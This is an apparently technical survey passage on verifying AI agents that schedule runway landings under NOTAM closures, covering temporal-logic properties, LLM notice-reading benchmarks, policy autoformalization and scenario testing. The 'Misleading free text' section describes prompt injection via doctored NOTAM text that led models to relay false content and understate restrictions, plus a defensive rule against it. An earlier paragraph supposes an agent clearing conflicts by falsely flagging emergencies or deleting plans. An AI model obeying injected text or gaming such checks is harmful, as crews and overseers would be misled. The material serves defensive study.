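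Software can use the rule about matching start and end times as a simple check. If somebody converts items B and C from local time to UTC but forgets the schedule, the times no longer match and the software can reject the notice. If the person converts none of the three, the times still match and the software misses the error.

Digital coding does not remove all free text. In *Digital NOTAM "variants"*, Eurocontrol expects that some situations will always lack a predefined scenario. Programs that read the text also cannot rely on uniform wording, because Eurocontrol's rules for producing it are guidelines that each country may adapt. In September 2023, Eurocontrol's *Item D, E Schedules* described the proposed algorithms for turning coded schedules back into text as relatively complex and not yet validated in practice.

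The FAA has its own business rules for encoding notices in AIXM and is replacing the systems that distribute them. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the new NOTAM Management Service began operating for early adopters on 29 September 2025. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, told its members that the older US NOTAM System was due to shut down on 18 April 2026, and the FAA confirmed in May that it had shut down. The agency planned to retire the other old system, the Federal NOTAM Service, later in the year, which would leave the new service as the only authoritative source.

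The FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs* describes digital data from which outside companies can produce graphical and plain-language briefings. The FAA's *Comparison Old To New NOTAM* shows "RWY 07/25 CLSD 1200-2000Z DLY" rewritten with "CLOSED daily" spelled out. The plainer wording helps pilots, but an agent gains more from the coded fields in the underlying data.

### One property for every notice

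To encode the closure, let each notice n have the following parts:

- place(n), the landing directions it covers, here 09 and 27
- start(n) and end(n), its period of validity
- hours(n), its daily schedule, here from 0800 up to but not including 1600
- exempt(n), the flights it excepts, here those with an emergency
- stop(n), the moment at which a cancellation or replacement takes effect, or infinity if there is none

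The notice is *in force* at time t under this condition:

in force(n, t) ⇔ start(n) ≤ t < end(n) ∧ t in hours(n) ∧ t < stop(n)

It blocks flight f from landing in direction r at time t if it covers that direction, is in force then and does not exempt the flight:

blocks(n, f, r, t) ⇔ r in place(n) ∧ in force(n, t) ∧ f not in exempt(n)

The property that the agent must satisfy, for every flight, direction and time, is then

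□(schedules f to land on r at t → no notice n known to the agent has blocks(n, f, r, t))

Scheduling an ordinary flight to land on runway 27 at 0900 violates this property, but scheduling it for 1630 does not, nor does a 0900 landing by a flight with an emergency.

The notice does not specify whether a landing at exactly 1600 is allowed, but the "<" signs in the encoding permit it. An end time can also be marked EST, for "estimated", or replaced by PERM. Since runway work often overruns, it is safest to set end(n) to infinity in both cases, so that the closure lasts until another message ends it.

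The international format has separate message types for new notices, replacements and cancellations. Brooker (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* that a new notice cannot cancel its own coded condition in its free text. So stop(n) should depend only on later messages of the right type, never on the text of n. A replacement must end the old notice and start the new one in a single step. If software handles these as two steps, the agent may plan a landing in the gap between them.

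A cancellation does not always mean the runway has reopened. Under Eurocontrol's rules, a cancellation's Q code normally has the condition letters AK, with text indicating that normal operations have resumed. If a new notice about the same situation will follow, the letters are XX instead. The encoding above would treat the runway as open as soon as either kind of cancellation arrives. A better version keeps the old notice in force after an XX cancellation until the new one arrives.

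The property also requires a flight to comply with each notice separately. Suppose a second notice closes runway 09/27 to all traffic from 1000 to 1100 because workers have dug up part of it. An emergency flight is exempt from the original closure but not from this one. The engineers should explicitly rank the rules to settle whether an emergency should ever override the second notice.

Because the property mentions no particular runway or date, a proof that the agent satisfies it for any n also covers future notices. Exhaustive testing is harder to extend. The function that checked a single fixed closure had 2,880 possible inputs. If the daily start and end can also be any minute, it has 1,440³ × 2, or about 6 billion. A computer could still test all of those, but adding dates, several notices and cancellations makes the full set too large to test.

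However, the proof covers only notices that fit the form. For example, a notice may close a runway to aircraft above a certain weight, and the agent cannot apply it unless exempt(n) can express weights. For other notices, the agent needs a fallback, such as treating the runway as closed until a person has read the notice. This is cautious but could make the agent nearly useless at an airport with many unusual notices.

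### An arrival delayed by 20 minutes

At 0700 the agent schedules a flight to land on runway 27 at 0750. The runway is open then, so the scheduling property holds. At 0740 the crew report a 20-minute delay, and the expected landing time becomes 0810, ten minutes into the closure.

If the agent's software records the delay as an updated estimate rather than a new scheduling action, nothing triggers the property again. The flight can then land at 0810 on a closed runway, and the trace still passes. The rule therefore has to cover existing plans as well as new ones. Let *conflict(f)* mean that flight f has a planned landing and some notice known to the agent blocks that landing at its most recent expected time.

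Simply requiring □¬conflict(f) would be too strict. The crew's report creates a conflict at once, before the agent has had any chance to respond, so no agent could satisfy the property. A deadline solves this problem:

□(conflict(f) → (¬lands(f) U[0,2 min] ¬conflict(f)))

In words, the conflict must end within two minutes, and the flight must not land before it ends. In the example, the agent has until 0742 to use the other runway, delay the landing until 1600 or send the flight elsewhere. If it does nothing, the trace violates the property at 0742, while there is still time for somebody to intervene. The original scheduling property is still needed because without it the agent could book landings during the closure and correct each one within two minutes.

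An agent could also end a conflict in unwanted ways. It might mark the flight as an emergency, so only the crew or a controller should be able to set the emergency flag. Or it might delete the flight's landing plan without replacing it. The separate requirement that every flight receive a landing time guards against this, provided it also covers flights that lose a time they already had.

Two minutes is only an example, and a suitable deadline depends on how long a crew needs to prepare for a different runway. Expected landing times are also uncertain, so the operator may want the agent to avoid landings planned for the last few minutes before a closure. That margin is best stored as a separate number, with the notice's times left unchanged, so that people can still compare the encoded notice with its source.

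### When the agent learns of a notice

The period when a notice applies is different from the time the agent receives it. Suppose at 0700 the agent schedules a landing for 0900, and a notice of a closure covering 0900 only reaches it at 0725. The agent made no mistake at 0700, because it did not know about the closure. The conflict begins at 0725, and the agent has until 0727 to change the plan.

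Suppose a fault in the message link delays the notice until 0915. The aircraft lands on a closed runway at 0900, yet the trace satisfies both properties, because each refers only to notices known to the agent. An oracle that has every published notice would fail this run, while one limited to the messages the agent received would pass it. Testers should use both, because if only the oracle with all the notices fails the run, the fault probably lies in the supply of notices and not in the agent's choices. This comparison requires the log to record when the authority published each notice and when the agent received it.

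The supply of notices then needs its own property, for example that each notice reaches the agent within five minutes of publication. This is an assumption about the environment, and it can fail badly. In January 2023, a shutdown of the old US notice system grounded flights nationwide, according to the FAA. An agent that receives no messages cannot tell from that alone whether the feed has failed or there are no new notices. One remedy is for the feed to send a signal at regular intervals even when there are no new notices, and for the agent to stop relying on its stored notices when the signal stops.

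### Diverting around closed airspace

Two of the airmanship properties from Webster and colleagues concern a notice that arrives in flight. The commander must re-plan any route affected by an airspace closure. In their example, a flight information service reports a smoke cloud with a radius of five nautical miles and a top at 10,000 feet.

Property 20 is, in words,

□(B(closure message received) → ◇B(diversion enacted))

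The message's description, region, position, radius and height are variables, so the formula applies to any closure, not only to this cloud. The number of closures the model checker tries depends on the messages that the environment model can send.

Property 21 is stronger than property 20. It requires the agent to send its route planner the details of the closure and ask for a diversion, receive a route, and then instruct the planner to enact it. The extra steps matter if a second closure follows the first. If the agent has never deleted its belief that it enacted the earlier diversion, property 20 holds as soon as the new message arrives, but property 21 still requires a new request with the new details.

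The model checker verified both properties, which establish that the agent responds to a closure message but set no deadline. The agent relies on a subsystem called Env to receive the notice and report that it affects the current route, and on the planner to calculate the diversion. Webster and colleagues explicitly assume that Env never passes on false reports and that the planner never returns invalid routes. If Env misreads a radius of 50 miles as five, the agent can satisfy both properties and still fly through the closed area. If Env misses the notice entirely, both properties hold vacuously.

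### How well language models read notices

When a notice exists only as text, a language model could read it in place of Env, to which Webster and colleagues assigned that task. NOTAM-Evolve tests this ability on 10,000 notices. Two expert dispatchers annotated each notice independently, with agreement of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a senior colleague resolved their differences. The answers often require inference. For example, when a notice closes a whole airport, the correct answer lists its runway as closed even though the text never mentions the runway.

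Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every field matched exactly. The average covers four tasks, on lighting, areas, runways and taxiways.

| System | Runway notices | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written text patterns | 44.3% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before training | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| The same model after NOTAM-Evolve training | 83.6% | 76.2% |
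| GPT-4o | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 82.8% |

In NOTAM-Evolve, the model looks up current facts about the airport, trains repeatedly on its own right and wrong answers, and finally reads five paraphrases of each notice and takes a majority vote. Without the paraphrases and the vote, the average score falls from 76.2% to 72.1%. The final scores may be slightly too high, because the training loop stops when accuracy on the test set reaches a target.

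Even at the best runway score, about one notice in six is encoded with at least one error. The scoring does not separate dangerous errors, such as a missed closure, from harmless ones. The output for a runway notice gives the airport, runway, affected aircraft types, whether takeoffs or landings are affected, and whether flights are international, domestic or regional. It has no field for a daily schedule or an emergency exception, both of which the runway example needs, and the instructions require the model to treat a partial closure as a full one. A model with a perfect score could therefore still encode the example wrongly.

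A related dataset by the same group covers more kinds of notice. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Knots*, annotated 12,347 notices from 194 flight information regions and tested five models. They measured F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the model found. The best results came from Gemini-2.5-Flash with five worked examples in its prompt:

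| Kind of notice | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Landing aids | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Ground facilities | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Flight hazards | 66.2% | 84.3% |
| Runways and taxiways | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| Airspace management | 68.5% | 77.4% |

These figures count individual fields, so they are not comparable with NOTAM-Evolve's scores for whole notices. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on airspace and hazards to longer texts and more rules to apply, with an average of 7.2 instructions for an airspace notice against 4.3 for a ground facility. Asking the models to reason step by step gave mixed results. Sampling several answers at higher randomness and taking a vote did not help, though the researchers show this for only one model and only on landing aids, where there was little room to improve.

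Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may well read notices better. Pre-Flight, an earlier benchmark that Brooker cites, has results for newer models, but its 300 multiple-choice questions test aviation knowledge, not the reading of notices. The strongest model, released in 2026, scored 82.7%, up from about 75% for the best model in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in a small, informal quiz. A model can know the regulations well and still misread a schedule, so this score does little to show whether an agent can trust a model's encoding. Each translation an agent relies on needs a separate check.

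### Misleading free text

The benchmarks assume that the text of a notice is truthful. Brooker studied the effect of adding misleading content to the free text while leaving the coded fields intact, so that the message remains valid. In the part that used real FAA notices, seven models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, assessed the notices for a flight crew. Without a defence, the models passed on misleading content as genuine in 6% to 40% of the affected cases, depending on the model. None did so on 60 unaltered notices. All seven also understated the severity of restrictions more often.

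The models did much better after Brooker added one rule to their instructions, that free text cannot override the condition coded in the Q line and that they must report any contradiction. On misleading texts written after the rule was final, all five commercial models stopped passing on the misleading content and understating the restriction. Two open-weight models remained partly vulnerable. For these, Brooker also used ordinary software to calculate a minimum severity from the Q code, which reduced understated assessments to none for one model and two out of 40 for the other.

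Under the rule, three of the commercial models raised false alarms on at most 3% of unaltered notices, but the other two did so on 18% and 57%. People who see a warning on every second notice are likely to start ignoring the warnings. Each result comes from a single run of 40 scenarios, so even a model with no observed failures could have a true failure rate of several per cent. The rule cannot help if somebody forges the coded fields to match the text, for instance in a false cancellation. Detecting that requires a comparison with another source.

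The runway example is harder to protect than a complete closure. Its Q code, QMRLT, shows only that the runway has some limitation, while the text gives the runway's name and the exception for emergencies. A model that compares the text with the Q line therefore could not distinguish a genuine exception from a false one. If the agent receives the digital notice, it can take the runway and the exception from coded fields without using a language model. If it receives only the text, it is safer to treat the runway as closed to every flight and leave exceptions to a controller.

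## Using language models to translate rules, and checking the translation

The policy for a single agent can run to hundreds of lines. In a test of agents that handle medical records, Hong and colleagues hand-coded checks for only 23 of the 88 rules in their safety policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, gave the same policy to a language model, which translated the rules into a formal language. Someone still has to check the translation, because software will strictly enforce a rule even if it is slightly wrong.

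### From clauses to rules

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) lays out the work in small steps, using the example of a musician who shares an album through a web app under a six-sentence policy.

1. **Number the clauses.** Ordinary software splits the document into sentences and gives each one a tag, so that every later rule can cite its source. Some sentences produce no rule of their own. "Requests not described here are denied" tells the translator how to read the others.
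2. **Map the terms to recorded data.** The language model proposes a vocabulary of users, actions and attributes, and a reviewer approves each item.
3. **Generate the rules.** The model writes one small condition for each requirement, and the reviewer compares it with its source sentence. Software combines the approved conditions into limits on what the finished policy must allow and may allow. The model then writes the policy itself.
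4. **Check the result.** A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for any request on which the policy breaks those limits. When the researchers deleted the rule against downloading tracks under embargo, the solver returned a case in which the album's producer downloads one.

The second step sets the vocabulary, and a poor choice can change what the policy permits. The album policy lets "band members" download tracks. If the vocabulary treats "band member" as a user role, a member of any band can download this album. In the researchers' run, the model instead recorded which band made the album and who belongs to it. Both vocabularies are valid, and Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can catch the wrong one, since every later check uses the same vocabulary. In the runway example, someone has to decide at this stage that "09/27" means two landing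 directions and that "emergency" means a flag set by the crew or a controller.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use a rule language called Datalog. A Datalog rule gives a conclusion and the conditions that together establish it. The runway rule might read

deny(a) :- schedules(a, f, r, t), covers(n, r), in_force(n, t), not exempt(n, f)

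The rule denies action a if a schedules flight f to land in direction r at time t and some notice n blocks that landing. Datalog rules can also trace influence through several steps, such as from a confidential file to a message based on it, and then to an email based on that message. Evaluating the rules on a finite set of facts always ends and gives a single verdict.

Mondl and colleagues, like Vatsa and colleagues, use Cedar, a language of "permit" and "forbid" rules in which a "forbid" rule overrides any conflicting "permit" rule. Cedar keeps no memory of earlier actions, so other software has to supply facts such as whether the customer has already confirmed. This restriction helps a companion tool prove that two policies permit exactly the same requests, or find a request on which they differ. Mondl and colleagues generate the policy vocabulary from the agent's tool definitions, which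 prevents the model from inventing a field that no tool has.

### Sound and complete translations

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways a translation can be right. Let A be the set of behaviours that the formal rule allows, and I the set that the writer of the original text meant to allow.

- The translation is *sound* if A ⊆ I, so that it admits only what was intended.
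- It is *complete* if I ⊆ A, so that it admits everything intended.

A faithful translation is both. Suppose a language model translates the runway notice and writes

deny(a) :- schedules(a, f, r, t), r = "09", 0800 ≤ t < 1600, not emergency(f)

This rule is well formed, and every term in it is in the vocabulary. A solver can confirm that it denies some landings and allows others, and that it contradicts no other rule. It nevertheless allows an ordinary flight to land on runway 27 at 0900. Two requests are enough to separate this rule from another faulty version and from the right one:

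| Version of the rule | Ordinary landing on 27 at 0900 | Emergency landing on 09 at 0900 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only "09" | Allowed, wrongly | Allowed | Complete but unsound |
| Covers both directions, omits the exception | Denied | Denied, wrongly | Sound but incomplete |
| Covers both directions and the exception | Denied | Allowed | Sound and complete |

For most business rules, an unsound translation allows harmful actions, while an incomplete one only blocks legitimate work. The runway rule is an exception because denying an emergency landing could kill people.

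### What the two main systems achieved

Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with and without enforcement of the translated rules. The models' instructions included the policy text in both cases. Enforcement raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks with enforcement.

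These results suggest that the translated rules seldom blocked something a task needed, which is some evidence of completeness. They give less evidence of soundness, since a rule can be too lax in situations that no task contains. For example, one airline rule requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a reservation, but the translation accepts any earlier confirmation in the conversation, even one about a different reservation. If the airline wants a separate confirmation for each change, the translation is unsound.

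Mondl and colleagues measured how often their rules would have blocked three agent set-ups in recorded runs of MedAgentBench, a set of medical-records tasks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules from the policy, and Claude Opus 4.7 added others from Hong and colleagues' program code. On ordinary tasks, agents tried to change a record in 259 runs, and the rules would have blocked 253 of them. In one set-up, Hong and colleagues' hand-coded checks were already active, and the new rules would still have blocked 85 of 86 such runs.

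Mondl and colleagues attribute the high block rate to their rules covering more of the policy than the hand-coded checks do. That may be so, but the block rate is weak evidence that the translation is complete, because a policy that forbade every change to every record would have blocked all 259 runs. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before it changes anything, and both requirements are in the policy. The recordings cannot show whether an agent told of the refusal would have asked for confirmation and then finished its task.

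### Tests with a solver

Solver tests can check a translation without a second interpretation of the text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports four such tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Most of the requirements have the form "if p, then q". C stands for background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative.

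| Test | Question for the solver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Can all the requirements hold at once? | Yes |
| Vacuity | Can p ever be true, given C? | Yes, for every conditional requirement |
| Violatability | Can p be true and q false, given C? | Yes, for every requirement |
| Redundancy | Do the other requirements already guarantee this one? | Yes, for 2 of the 64 |

(For the 25 requirements without an "if", the last two tests ask whether the requirement itself can fail.)

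One of the two redundant requirements applies when the pressure in the blood line falls below its lower limit. Another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the solver assumes that the machine always meets the second requirement, the first never applies. The vacuity test did not flag the first requirement because it considers each requirement with only the background facts. If an engineer deleted the first requirement, the machine would have no rule for when the pressure control fails. Hall and Eiers rightly treat redundancy as a reason to look again, not as proof of an error.

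All four tests examine only the formulas, not the source text. They can find a rule that contradicts another or can never apply, but they would not flag the rule that covers only runway 09.

### Translating back

A reviewer who can't read formulas can have a language model describe them in ordinary language. The model should not be given the source text, because it may repeat the original wording and hide an error in the formula. For the faulty runway rule, it should describe a ban on landing on "runway 09", and a reviewer who knows the airport would notice that 27 is missing.

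Hall and Eiers automated the comparison. A model described each formula, the description was translated into a new formula, and a solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. They were equivalent for all 64 dialysis requirements. For a pump that delivers pain medication, they were equivalent for 135 of 144 requirements at the first attempt and for the other nine after one round of repair.

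If a model accurately describes a wrong formula, translating the description back gives the same wrong formula, so the automated round trip mainly tests whether the model can describe and rewrite formulas consistently. Dai and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash. The method accepted at least one specification for 52% of the problems, although the models had produced a correct one for only 13%. So for at least three-quarters of the problems where it accepted a specification, every specification it accepted was wrong.

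### Asking a language model to judge

Another model can compare the description, or the rule itself, with the source. Mondl and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the rules match the meaning of the policy. Palumbo and colleagues check in both directions: every requirement should have at least one rule, and every rule should have a basis in the source. This catches omitted clauses and invented rules. The faulty runway rule could still pass, because it and its requirement can be matched to each other.

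*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that translates English statements about what Java code should do into formulas. A model describes each candidate formula in English, and a judge scores how well the clauses of that description match those of the original statement. In the paper's main example, two faulty candidates received full marks. One had an extra parenthesis and would not compile, and the other crashed when the inserted item was empty. The judge missed both faults because it compared only the English sentences, where neither was visible.

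Monty also tries to compile each candidate, which exposed the extra parenthesis, and runs those that compile on automatically generated test inputs, which exposed the crash. With the small model Qwen2.5-Coder, the full method raised the share of its answers that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. A judge is useful for sorting candidates, but it seems unwise to make its approval the last check.

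### Comparing independent translations

If a sentence has two plausible readings, repeated translations may not all use the same one. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each of 64 dialysis requirements five times and used the solver to check whether the translations were equivalent. For 12 requirements, they were not. One requirement gave a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, and the solver showed that the translations disagreed about whether the range included its endpoints. A model then rewrote the 12 requirements until their translations agreed. The user receives the new wording for review, which is essential because the model may have chosen the wrong reading.

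Agreement among translations proves less than disagreement does, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. One task in Dai and colleagues' study asks for the largest position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts by Qwen3.6-Flash, the most common formula, which appeared eight times, wrongly allowed the answer −1 even when such a position exists. The correct formula appeared five times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

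Dai and colleagues try to stop the model from repeating its mistakes by having it write each specification in two formal languages. They build both languages from pieces of earlier attempts, but arrange the pieces so that the model cannot copy a formula's structure from one to the other. They accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The table compares this with the other methods. "Correct" means that the specification accepted every correct test output and rejected the outputs of all the faulty programs.

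| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct: HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted specification: HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 41.8% | 28.1% | – | – |
| Translating back and forth | 70.6% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 52.0% |
| Most common answer | 62.7% | 57.9% | 73.3% | 48.8% |
| Two languages | 68.8% | 63.9% | 29.8% | 8.8% |

The first two columns of figures are for Qwen3.6-Flash in its reasoning mode, and the last two cover all three model settings in the study. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the two-language method was the most accurate, but about a third of what it accepted was wrong. It also accepted nothing for more than nine in ten of the harder problems, which is acceptable if a person handles those problems.

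### Example cases for an expert

A controller or pilot who cannot judge a formula can easily answer "An ordinary flight asks to land on 27 at 0900. Should the agent allow it?", and the answer exposes the faulty runway rule. Knowing which cases to ask about is harder. When two candidate formulas differ, software can look for a case where they give different results, as Monty does. In the Java example, the question was what should happen when the inserted item is empty.

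Comparing candidate translations produces questions only where the candidates differ. If every translation covers only runway 09, comparing them will not produce a question about runway 27, and an expert has to think of it unaided. Experts also make mistakes, especially about unusual cases. Monty's tests did not measure how often they do, because a program that had the correct answers stood in for the user.

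Planted errors can show how sensitive a set of checks is. Hall and Eiers made 256 changes to requirements, such as changing a limit, and detected 249 of them by comparison with the original encoding. The comparison relied on a trusted version, which nobody has when translating a document for the first time.

### Why no tool can confirm intent

Suppose two airports publish the same sentence, "Runway 09/27 closed 0800 to 1600". One means to allow a landing at exactly 1600 and the other does not. A tool that receives only the sentence and a formula must return the same verdict for both airports, so it is wrong about one of them. A better model would not change this, because the input does not contain the information that separates the two cases.

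The airports could settle the question about 1600 by adding a glossary or worked examples, but somebody would have to interpret those too, and they would leave other questions open. In Dai and colleagues' formal version of this point, a solver can compare one formula with another, but only the user knows the set I of intended behaviours.

One programming task in their study asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but does not say what should happen if the second word is empty. In one of the two formal languages, all ten translations required the answer "true" for that case. In the other, eight out of ten required "false". Using either language alone would have suggested a confident answer, but comparing the two showed that the person who wrote the task should be asked which answer was intended.

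For an official rule, that person may be a regulator or a lawyer rather than the engineer who runs the tool. Palumbo and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the system follows the formal policy, so if the formal rules permit an unsafe action, the system will permit it too.

### How accurate the translations are

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a starting state, a goal and the available actions, so that a planning program can work out what to do. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were correct in meaning on one benchmark. They did not run this experiment, and for PDDL they rely on an earlier survey, *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025).

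The lower figure, 24.8%, comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4o on translating descriptions of simple planning problems, such as rearranging blocks, into PDDL without worked examples. Of the translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. About seven in ten would therefore have led a planner to a valid plan for the wrong task. The origin of the 34.2% figure is less certain, so 24.8% is safer to quote.

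That figure is also old and covers one model on one kind of task, and none of the task's descriptions were safety rules. Even in 2024, results depended heavily on the method. Tantakoun and colleagues report that a system called TIC reached nearly 100% on a different set of planning tasks with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, by first translating into an intermediate form and then applying a logical reasoner.

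In the closest recent result for policy rules, Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna 200 written requirements together with the correct vocabulary. When the model wrote the Cedar policies directly, 66.0% of them permitted exactly the right requests, compared with 89.0% when it used the step-by-step method. Newer models and better methods have clearly improved on the 2024 result, though the tasks differ too much to measure the improvement.

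With an error in one policy out of nine, the translations still need human review, and these texts were easier than most regulations. The researchers had written them by restating precise specifications in ordinary language, so each had one definite meaning. They also tested requirements from three real projects, for which the model had to create the vocabulary as well. Of 316 example requests, the step-by-step method could express 270 and decided 268 of those correctly. The 46 requests that its vocabulary could not express would need a fallback. Direct translation could express 253 and decided only 109 of those correctly, mostly because its vocabulary for one project was too general to keep important distinctions.

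## Designing scenarios and searching for failures

Testers can use a correct formula to check a run, but they still have to choose which runs to check. They can list the situations that matter and test the agent in each one, or use a program to search for a situation in which the agent fails.

### From operating conditions to test cases

Testers first write down the conditions in which developers intend the agent to work, which car engineers call the *operational design domain*. For the runway agent, these might be one airport with two runways, crews who report their delays, and notices that fit the standard form. Tests outside these conditions check something different, for example whether the agent alerts a person by passing on a notice it cannot parse.

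*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a scenario becomes more exact in three stages. A *functional scenario* describes a situation in ordinary language, such as "a delay pushes a flight into a runway closure". A *logical scenario* has parameters with ranges, such as a landing time between 0700 and 1700 and a delay of up to an hour. A *concrete scenario* has one value for each parameter, and adding a pass criterion makes it a test case.

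The parameters can come from experts, who work from regulations and known hazards, or from recorded data. Experts overlook things, and recordings contain only what happened while somebody was recording. For the runway agent, the earlier discussion of notices suggests four factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Requested landing time | 0730, 0750, 0800, 1550, 1600 |
| Closure notice | None; known before scheduling; arrives after scheduling; cancelled before scheduling |
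| Delay | None, 10 minutes, 20 minutes |
| Emergency | No, yes |

In each test, one flight asks at 0700 to land on runway 27. A late notice arrives at 0710, and the crew report any delay ten minutes before the requested landing time. Most of the landing times are at or near the start or end of the closure because programmers easily confuse "before 1600" with "up to and including 1600".

Neurohr and colleagues warn that any short list of values leaves gaps. If the agent ignores delays of less than five minutes, a flight due at 0757 that runs four minutes late will land on a closed runway at 0801, but none of the tests in the table would show this.

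Testers should decide on the oracle before the first run, so that they aren't tempted to excuse a strange result afterwards. It can use the properties already written: the agent never schedules a blocked landing, it resolves any conflict within two minutes, and every flight receives a landing time. It should also flag an agent that keeps flights off 09/27 after the notice has been cancelled, because this is safe but wastes a runway.

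### Covering every pair of values

The four factors give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. If a run takes a few seconds, it makes sense to run them all. Vehicle simulations are slower. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta) reports five to ten minutes per run for a driving simulator. At that rate, 120 runs take 10 to 20 hours, and every new factor multiplies the total.

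*Pairwise testing* reduces the number of tests by requiring only that each pair of values from two different factors occur together in at least one test. A landing time and a notice state can be paired in 5 × 4 = 20 ways, and each test can contain only one of these pairs, so the suite needs at least 20 tests.

Twenty tests are also enough. We can number the landing times 0 to 4 and the notice states 0 to 3, in the order of the table, and write one test for each pair. The remainder after dividing the sum of the two numbers by 3 selects the delay, and an odd sum means an emergency. Each landing time is then tested with every delay and both emergency values, and so is each notice state. The sums run from 0 to 7, so all six combinations of delay and emergency value also occur.

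The smaller suite can miss faults that need three or four particular values at once. Suppose that when a crew reports a delay, the agent rechecks the landing only against notices it already had when it scheduled the flight. The fault shows up when an ordinary flight is due at 0750, the notice arrives late, and a delay of 10 or 20 minutes follows. The suite has only one test with a 0750 landing and a late notice, and in that test the flight has an emergency and no delay, so the faulty agent passes all 20 tests.

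The pairwise suite's weakness is that it includes few of the combinations in which the closure restricts the agent. In 16 of the 120 combinations, an ordinary flight has a requested or delayed landing time that the notice blocks, and the suite contains only three of these. Adding the other 13 gives a suite of 33 tests, which catches this fault and is just over a quarter of the full set. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 60 tests.

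### Checking that the intended scenario happened

A test run can miss the situation it was planned to test even when the agent makes no mistake. For example, if the runway agent takes 12 minutes to schedule the flight, the "late" notice of 0710 arrives before scheduling instead of after it.

Goyal and colleagues gave a model checker the claim that a certain sequence of traffic positions on a motorway can never occur, then used the counterexample it returned as a script for producing that sequence. They obtained 144 scripts, which they combined with four kinds of weather and three starting positions to give 1,728 simulations for each of four AI driving agents. A monitor then checked separately whether the intended sequence occurred and whether the car behaved correctly. A crash is worth investigating even if the intended sequence did not occur, but a pass without that sequence is no evidence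 of how the agent would handle it.

The intended sequence occurred in 816 of the 1,728 runs for the agent called Interfuser, but in only 235 for the agent called TCP. The tests were partly responsible, because the model assumed a steady speed and the simulated cars' speeds varied. Crash counts alone would make TCP look far safer, since it hit a vehicle in front in 19 runs, compared with 253 for Interfuser, but TCP also failed to reach its destination in 1,020 runs.

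### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, most runs in a fixed test suite pass, and testers learn little from them. In *falsification*, a search program chooses new runs to try to make the agent fail.

A program that searches for failures needs a description of the situations it may try. Scenic is a language for writing scenarios with ranges in place of fixed values. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used it to describe a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses its path. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and walks on. A companion tool, VerifAI, draws values from these ranges, simulates each case and checks the trace against a property written in temporal logic.

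A *robustness score* indicates where to search next, unlike a verdict of "pass". It is positive when the run satisfies the property and negative when the run violates it, and its size is the margin. For the runway rule, each ordinary landing on 09/27 is scored by the number of minutes between it and the start or end of the closure, whichever is nearer. The score is negative if the landing falls inside the closure. The run's score is the lowest of the landing scores.

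Suppose three flights land at 0730, 0752 and 1640. Their scores are 30, 8 and 40, so the run scores 8, the lowest of the three. If the search delays the second flight by four minutes and the agent doesn't change the plan, the run's score falls to 4, which suggests trying a longer delay. With a 12-minute delay, the flight lands at 0804 and the score is −4, so the search has found a violation.

Optimisation programs automate the search for failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes genetic algorithms that combine the parameters of two near-failures to try to produce a worse case. When the search has to choose sequences of movements by other vehicles, researchers more often use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the scores of earlier attempts.

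The search works best if small changes to a scenario cause small changes in the score. Neurohr and colleagues point out that this may not hold for systems with machine-learned perception, since a tiny change to an image can alter what a network detects. Yes-or-no factors are also difficult because no sequence of small steps leads from "notice received" to "notice lost", so the search has to try both. The search can also settle on one cluster of failures and miss another, which is a reason to repeat it from different starting points.

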